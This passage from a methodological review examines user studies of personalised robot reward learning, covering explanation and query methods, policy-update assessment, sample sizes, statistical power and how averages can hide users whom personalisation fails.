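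This is better evidence for explanations, but it doesn't fully separate the explanation's effect on people from the effect of changing the algorithm either. As the method is described, the program treats any answer that follows an explanation as a judgement of only the feature named in it, and chooses its questions accordingly. A cleaner test would give the explanation to half the participants and have the program treat everyone's answers the same way.

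Focusing on one feature also caused problems in the follow-up's simulations. With a single neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the learned reward function worse. The answers showed how the user felt about the laptop but not how to weigh it against everything else. One participant had the same difficulty, unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

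### Better questions without an explanation

The method in *CRED* (March 2026) tries to ask the user more informative questions, without telling them anything about what the robot has got wrong. The program keeps a range of reward functions that might be the user's, picks several that differ, and plans the best route for each. It then asks the user to compare the two routes whose comparison should narrow the range most. It can also change the scene, for example by turning a stretch of grass into gravel, if that would make the routes differ in a more informative way.

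Twenty-five participants answered six questions per task with this method and with each of two others. One of these showed random routes in randomly altered scenes. The other followed the program's current best guess about the user, with some random variation, in a single scene. In the table-top task, a robot carried coffee past fruit, accessories and electronics. In the navigation task, a delivery robot crossed a town with several kinds of ground. The table gives medians.

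| | *CRED* | Random routes | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, table-top | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, every advantage for the new method was significant except its lead over random routes in table-top accuracy.

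People found these comparisons easier as well as more effective. Ease matters because a question that is informative in theory can still be hard to answer. Random routes had done well in simulated navigation because they varied so widely, but real participants found them hard to interpret, a problem simulated users don't have.

The researchers based the true reward function for these correlations on the instructions they gave participants. In the table-top task, the preferred behaviour was to avoid passing over electronics. In the navigation task, it was to avoid crossing asphalt roads, and participants were also told that grass might use more energy. The researchers then converted these instructions into numbers. In the navigation task, the penalty was 5 points per unit of asphalt, 2 per unit of grass, 0.1 per unit of paved or concrete ground, and 1 per unit of path length.

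The numbers are more precise than the instructions. Suppose one route crosses one unit of asphalt and two of paving, and another of the same length crosses three units of grass. Leaving out length, the first route has a penalty of 5.2 points and the second a penalty of 6, so the route across the asphalt counts as correct. A participant who remembers only that the robot should avoid asphalt will choose the grass, and her answer will lower the correlation even though she followed the instructions. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 1 in the navigation task may therefore come from translating the instructions into numbers rather than from poor learning. The same numbers applied to all three methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual scores.

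In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) use a measure that doesn't need such numbers. It counts how often a reward function agrees with a person's choices between pairs of behaviours, subtracts the number of disagreements and, if there are no ties, divides by the total number of choices. If a function agrees with 12 of 15 choices and disagrees with the other three, its score is (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.6. Researchers could use this measure with people's own preferences, although it shares the weaknesses of any measure that depends on a sample of behaviours.

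In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a spacecraft in a simple simulator, trying to match the choices of an expert (one of the researchers). All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw a score for how well their reward function agreed with the expert's choices. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions touched down on the pad in 63% of landings, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The six also had a lower overall workload. The score helped even though it didn't explain why an agent had failed.

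A robot's questions can also explain what it has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), 50 online participants could tell what a robot did and didn't know from the questions it asked. For example, if a robot has stopped asking about the laptop, its owner can reasonably conclude that it has learned that part of the task. Robots that chose questions only to reveal their knowledge learned as slowly as robots that asked at random, but robots that chose questions both to reveal their knowledge and to gain information learned as quickly as those that asked only to gain information.

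### Teaching over several rounds

Merker and colleagues' participants corrected the robot once per task and never saw the result. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid to one of two goals, giving five demonstrations per round for up to ten rounds. After every round, one group watched five of the robot's runs, with successes and failures shown in proportion to how often each occurred. The other group saw such runs only at the end. Both groups could see the robot's overall performance as a percentage.

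The robot reached 100% for everyone who watched the runs. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them still did not reach 100%. The group that watched also needed significantly fewer demonstrations and predicted the robot's behaviour more accurately, though part of that advantage may have come from having just seen the same policy run. People's ratings of their own understanding again didn't differ significantly between the groups.

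Watching the robot helped here, but it had no measurable effect in Merker and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the failures here were easy to locate. If a robot gets stuck whenever it starts from the left, it clearly needs a demonstration from the left. When a robot carries a mug safely but a little too close to a laptop, it is less obvious which demonstration it needs. Without seeing the runs, people had trouble telling where more teaching was needed, and one who "saw no change" in the percentage gave up.

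However, the performance figure measured competence more than fit. Participants were told to use the preferred goal whenever the robot had enough moves to reach it, and the other goal otherwise. But a run counted as a success if it ended at any goal the participant had demonstrated, so a robot that always went to the less preferred goal could have scored 100%.

Another approach is to train the teacher in advance. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) gave novices practice with augmented-reality cues that showed where to move, how to grip and how fast to go. The study involved 20 novices. When trained participants later gave demonstrations without the cues, the resulting robots were more successful than those taught by untrained people. The researchers also found evidence that the skill lasted two months. This result is also about success at the task rather than fit to the user, and trained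 users still have to know what they want to demonstrate.

### Telling whether an update helped

Once an agent has changed, its user has to decide whether to keep the new version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people make this decision in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Their agent could turn, step forward and pick up coloured balls on a grid. They assigned the preference as a set of scores: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for stepping in lava and −0.1 for each move.

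In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the moves they disagreed with. A program then chose from a small set of ready-made policies the one that best agreed with all the corrections so far, and proposed it as an update. The researchers warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. The control group got each update automatically. The other three groups compared the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

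The analysis covered 280 people. In the control group, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, so someone who accepted every update would be right 65% of the time. People who saw the most contrasting board judged this overall change significantly more accurately than any other group. Those who saw the board they had just corrected were the best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, and significantly better than the two groups that saw other boards. But seeing that board gave them much less information about the others.

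The difference was greatest when an update did harm. People who saw the contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the corrected board did so 42.0% of the time, accepting most of the harmful updates despite the warning. An agent can easily improve where its user corrected it and get worse elsewhere, and a replay of the corrected scene shows only the improvement.

Participants' satisfaction ratings did not match their agents' scores. The groups rated the demonstrations about equally overall, and those who saw the corrected board gave significantly higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. They were right about that, since they were watching their own correction. But participants who saw the contrasting board ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 in the control group.

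The contrasting board can also mislead. If a new policy gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the other, it is better on average, but the participant will see only the board where it lost. A cautious user may want to see that board, but if she rejected the update, her answer would count as wrong.

A bigger obstacle for personalised agents is that the program used the assigned scores to find the contrasting board. At home, the program doesn't have the owner's true reward function. It could use the one it has learned, but if that function leaves out the laptop, nothing would lead the program to pick a scene with a laptop in it. Choosing the scene where the two policies' actions differ most would avoid this problem, but it might show the owner a difference she doesn't care about.

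## What studies with a few dozen participants can establish

When Merker and colleagues tested explanations in May 2026, only 12 people guided the physical arm, a sample the researchers call modest. Studies with physical robots are usually small because each session needs the robot, a safe space and an experimenter. Researchers accept the small samples because these studies provide evidence that an online survey can't. For example, participants can feel how a real arm resists when they push it, or try a feeding robot three times in a day and tell whether its changes suited them.

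Critics argue that a study of a dozen people can't support claims about users in general, let alone about how users differ. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of research on real-time feedback, in which a person rates an agent while it acts. They write that most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. Designers know what their algorithm needs, so an agent that learns well from them may not learn as well from other people. The *GUIDE* study had 50 participants with no prior knowledge of the algorithms or tasks.

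That is a large sample for this kind of research. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites sample sizes for user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a human–computer interaction conference. The median study had 20 participants, and three quarters had 46 or fewer. The table sorts the main experiments on personalised agents and explanations by size.

| Study | People | What they worked with | Design | Preference or fault |
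|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PbARL (2024) | 8 | Physical feeding arm | Within-subjects | Own preference |
| Wang and colleagues, PrefCLM (2025) | 10 | Physical feeding arm | Within-subjects | Own preference |
| Merker and colleagues (May 2026) | 12 | Physical arm | Within-subjects | Assigned preference |
| Merker and colleagues (October 2026) | 12 | Clips of a simulated arm | Within-subjects | Assigned preference |
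| Muslimani and Taylor (2024) | 16 | Clips of simulated poles | Within-subjects | Assigned preference |
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | 20 | Three simulated tasks | Unclear | Assigned preference, planted fault |
| Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) | 23 | Physical painting robot | Within-subjects | Own preference |
| *CRED* (2026) | 25 | Pairs of robot routes | Within-subjects | Assigned preference |
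| Gu and colleagues (2024) | 26 | Simulated robot on a grid | Between-subjects | Assigned preference |
| Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) | 33 | Adaptive websites | Within-subjects | Own preference |
| *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) | 34 | Replies from an assistant | Within-subjects | Own preference |
| Narayan (2025) | 39 | Simulated robots on a grid | Between-subjects | Known policy |
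| Zhang and colleagues, *GUIDE* (2024) | 50 | Three simulated games | Probably within-subjects | Assigned goal |
| Olson and colleagues (2021) | 60 | Videos and images of an Atari game | Mixed | Planted fault |
| Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) | 60 | Crashes in a driving simulator | Between-subjects | Natural failures |
| Silver and colleagues (2025) | 60 | Web survey about feeding | Within-subjects | Own preference |
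| Singh and colleagues (2025) | 70 | Videos of a coffee-making agent | Between-subjects | Planted fault |
| Chen and Parker (2021) | 100 | Pictures of routes | Within-subjects | Own preference |
| Towers and colleagues (2025) | 100 | Explanations of Atari agents | Within-subjects | Known goal |
| Solomon and colleagues (2025) | 280 | Simulated agent on a grid | Between-subjects | Assigned preference |

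The four studies with a physical robot had at most 23 participants each, and all four were within-subjects.

### Many answers from few people

A small study can still collect hundreds of answers, but 240 answers from 20 people tell researchers less than one answer each from 240 people. Someone who is good at spotting faults will probably do well on most of the tasks, so her later answers add less than her first. The within-person correlation ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (all the same). If each person gives m answers and there are n answers in total, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

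n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Peng and colleagues collected 240 answers, 12 from each of 20 people. If we assume ρ, the correlation between answers from the same person, is 0.2, those are worth 240 / (1 + 11 × 0.2), or 75 independent answers. Recruiting more people helps more than adding tasks. Forty people doing six tasks each would also give 240 answers, but these would be worth 120 independent ones. Twenty people doing 100 tasks each would give 2,000 answers, worth only about 96.

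The result depends heavily on ρ. In the Valencia website study, differences between students accounted for 76% of the remaining variation in satisfaction. With a ρ of 0.76, 240 ratings from 20 people would give about as much information as 26 independent ratings.

Peng and colleagues' significance test didn't allow for correlation between answers from the same person. Their main result would probably remain significant after a correction, because they tested each environment separately and people did only three or six tasks in each. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, a result that only just reached p < .001 would weaken to about p = 0.005 with three tasks per person and p = 0.02 with six. If everyone answered in both conditions, which the paper leaves unclear, the researchers should have compared each person's answers between the two conditions.

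Taking several answers from each person is less of a problem when researchers only want to know what kinds of mistake people make. Hilpert and colleagues' 816 statements came from 34 people, but one clear statement is enough to show that a mistake occurs.

### What a dozen people can show

Suppose eight people each choose between a personalised agent and a standard one, and seven choose the personalised one. If they had all chosen at random, there would be 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of choices. In 18 of them, at least seven people choose the same agent, so p = 18/256, or about 0.07. This calculation is called a sign test, and the result is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If ten out of 12 people choose the personalised agent, p is about 0.04, which is below the threshold even though the share is slightly smaller.

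A small study can easily miss a real preference. If 75% of users would prefer the personalised agent, a study of 12 people has only a 39% chance of finding ten or more who do. This chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* bases its power calculation on the number of participants, not the number of choices they made. About 32 people would give 80% power if 74% of users preferred the personalised reply. The study recruited 34 people, who preferred it only 62% of the time. With one choice per person, a study would need about 134 people to detect a preference that weak. Collecting several choices from each person reduces that number by an amount that depends on how consistent each person's choices are.

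Researchers measure effects on scores and ratings in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average. *MOFU* (2025), a study of a fluffy robot that expands and contracts, calculated that two separate groups of 64 people were needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power. If everyone tries both versions, the study needs about 34 people instead of 128 when people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 65 when the scores are uncorrelated.

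Recent robot studies rely on this saving in participants. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) assumed a correlation of 0.5 and planned for 30 people. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) made the same assumption and calculated that it needed 21 people, measured five times each. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) had 15 people walk with a robot guide dog, a sample size chosen to detect only a large effect. If such a study finds no difference between two settings, users may still moderately prefer one.

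Twelve people are enough to detect a very large effect. A simple within-subjects comparison with 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. In Merker and colleagues' October study, targeted questions improved reward recovery by an average of about 3.2 standard deviations of the participants' gains, and explanations improved it by about 2.4. If gains follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 100 would not benefit from the explanations. That estimate applies only to people like these 12, who were pursuing an assigned goal.

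### Statistical safeguards and the errors they prevent

A mixed-effects model prevents researchers from treating repeated answers as if they came from different people. A simple version is:

score = μ + u + (β + v) × condition + noise

The condition is 0 for the standard agent and 1 for the personalised one. μ is the average score for the standard agent, and β is the average benefit of personalisation. Each person has their own u, which is high for a generous rater, and their own v, which is positive for someone who benefits more than average. Leaving out u treats 240 answers as if they came from 240 different people, and leaving out v means assuming that personalisation helps everyone equally.

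Merker and colleagues' May analysis included a term like u and allowed for the order of the conditions. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of 32 people, used a version designed for rating scales, which doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5.

Correction for multiple comparisons guards against mistaking luck for a finding when researchers run many tests. If they run eight independent tests and there is no real effect in any of them, there is a 34% chance that at least one gives p < 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Singh and colleagues' results for all four coffee-making scenarios remain significant after this correction, since the threshold becomes 0.0125 and their largest p-value was 0.0057.

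Gajcin and Dusparic compared two kinds of explanation on eight ratings and reported four significant differences, without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction the threshold is 0.00625, and none of the four passes, since the smallest p-value was 0.0085. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect a difference in only one direction. For confidence, p was 0.034, which would be about 0.07 in a two-sided test. The Bonferroni correction is strict when ratings rise and fall together, as these probably did, so the differences may be real. Still, the finding that fuller explanations made people more confident needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

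Counterbalancing guards against order effects, but people can still learn something in one condition and use it in the next. In Merker and colleagues' May study, the robot always neglected the person in its first task and the laptop in its second. Half of the participants heard the explanations before they did the condition without guidance, so they may have guessed what the robot needed. This would make explanations look less useful than they are. Comparing only the first condition each person did would avoid the problem, but with 12 people that leaves four per condition.

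Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the main measure, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis before collecting data. It prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result afterwards. Chen and Parker's result, for instance, depended on whether they asked about satisfaction or liking. If researchers name the main question in advance, readers can tell whether such a result confirms a prediction or is an exploratory finding that needs further testing.

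### What *GUIDE* found about individual differences

In *GUIDE*, people trained agents in a bowling game and two maze games, all with continuous actions. For ten minutes, they rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the program added their ratings to the game's reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate each person's ratings, and it then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes. In the maze games, agents trained this way by all 50 people had success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than agents trained with an improved version of an older feedback method. In bowling, the methods did about equally well.

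Before training any agents, participants took six short tests of abilities such as reacting quickly and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the full group did on average. Since the full group includes those 15, the gap between them and the other 35 must be larger. The result would be more convincing with a cut-off fixed in advance, because a researcher could also have compared the top 10 or the top 20.

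Zhang and colleagues report a significant correlation between people's test rankings and their agents' performance (p = 0.001). Its strength is unknown because the printed coefficient is greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. A mental rotation test and a similar test of fitting shapes together predicted success best. Six tests and three games give 18 pairings, so about one would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if none of the tested abilities mattered.

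The link between reaction time and success in hide-and-seek, one of the maze games, has a plausible cause. People take time to react, so the program matches each rating to what the agent did a moment earlier. After trying the system themselves, the researchers set this delay to one second for every participant in the maze games. If a participant takes two seconds to react, the program matches her ratings to the wrong actions, and her agent learns badly even if her judgement is excellent. Setting the delay separately for each person might help, and the researchers had already measured everyone's reaction time.

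*CREW* (2024), which describes the software behind *GUIDE*, reports a similar pattern for 50 people using the older feedback method. They may well have been the same 50 people, in which case this isn't an independent replication. Both studies defined success as winning the game, so neither shows whether the agents suited their trainers. But a personalised agent could fail for the same reason, and researchers might wrongly conclude that its owner had unusual preferences.

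### Who takes part

If quick reactions and spatial skill help people train agents, a study of students may overestimate how well a method will work for everyone else. Participants in Merker and colleagues' October study were 23.8 years old on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 years. The participants who searched for a flawed agent in Olson and colleagues' study were all between 18 and 40, and about half were undergraduates.

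Singh and colleagues' online participants were aged 19 to 73, with an average of 41. But researchers often restrict online samples too. Towers and colleagues accepted only people in North America and the UK who spoke English as their first language and had finished secondary school. They also removed anyone who got both questions about the instructions wrong. These restrictions make the answers more reliable but exclude some of the people most likely to misunderstand an explanation at home.

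Towers and colleagues tested whether age, gender, education or knowledge of AI or Ms. Pacman predicted how accurately participants identified the agents' goals. Together these characteristics explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, though even unrelated characteristics would explain some of it by chance. The researchers concluded that none was a useful predictor, so recruiting a balanced mix of ages and backgrounds can't be assumed to balance the skills that affect accuracy.

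Experience with robots can also affect the results. Participants in Merker and colleagues' May study rated their experience at 4.2 out of 7 on average. People who have guided a robot arm before may find it easier to control the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop at once. Beginners might therefore need the explanations more, or might struggle to act on them.

For assistive robots, it matters even more whether participants resemble the intended users. Sighted people wearing blindfolds tested the robot guide dog, and they may want a different pull on the handle from someone who has walked with a real guide dog for years.

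### When an average hides the users who lose out

Suppose 20 people rate a personalised agent and a standard one. Fifteen give the personalised agent two points more, and five give it two points less. The average gain is one point, the same as if all 20 had given it one point more. This gain is significant (p is about 0.02), so the researchers report a success even though a quarter of the participants preferred the standard agent.

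*CRED* reports a median correlation of 0.51 in the table-top task when questions followed the program's current best guess about the user, but the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of participants, was 0.88 wide. A correlation can't exceed 1, so about a quarter of participants must have had correlations of 0.12 or below. The method learned almost nothing useful from them, although everyone had the same instructions. With *CRED*'s own method, the interquartile range was 0.01.

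*GUIDE* also reports the share of people who trained an agent to each level of performance. This shows how many people had little success with a method, which an average can't show. In the maze games, more people trained agents to these levels with *GUIDE* than with the older method.

Small studies may miss the users a method fails. If a method fails one user in ten, a study of 12 people has a 28% chance of including none of them. With 50 people, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A method that works for all 12 participants could still fail up to about 22% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level.

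Disagreement between users can also look like indifference. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* compared ways of improving how language models reason about people's thoughts. Its two groups of 50 were large enough to detect even weak agreement about which methods were best. It found no strong, consistent preference and concluded that the differences between methods were probably subtle. But the power calculation used Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank the options. If half the participants strongly preferred one method and the other half strongly preferred another, W would still be low.

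The same doubt applies to the rankings in Merker and colleagues' October study, which showed no significant overall preference. One participant found it helpful to get "a cue about which feature to attend to", while another "liked balancing" the features without a cue. These two may have had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the average. Researchers could check by asking everyone to rank the conditions again on another day. People who disagree with each other will each repeat their own ranking more consistently than people who don't care.

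Repeated measurements also help to separate users whom personalisation fails from users who had one bad session. Chance in training can also cause a bad result, because training on the same data can give a different result each time. Merker and colleagues therefore repeated the reward learning 100 times for their May study and used the median. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* trained five reward models for each of eight people, using that person's ratings. Repeating the training reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show whether a person would give the same ratings next week.

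To find that out, researchers need more answers from the same person. If one of the 20 participants compares the two agents ten times without knowing which is which, and chooses the standard one nine times, p is about 0.02 for her alone. But if all 20 took this test and none had a real preference, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one chose the same agent nine or more times. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 people, only choosing the same agent all ten times would be statistically significant. A mixed-effects model can instead use everyone's repeated answers to estimate how much v varies. Researchers can also invite back the people who seem to lose out for another session.

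Long laboratory sessions are well suited to measuring how well an agent works for each participant. If twelve people each made many comparisons with a real robot, researchers could find that it reliably fails two of them. They would need a larger and more varied sample to find out how many other users are like those two.
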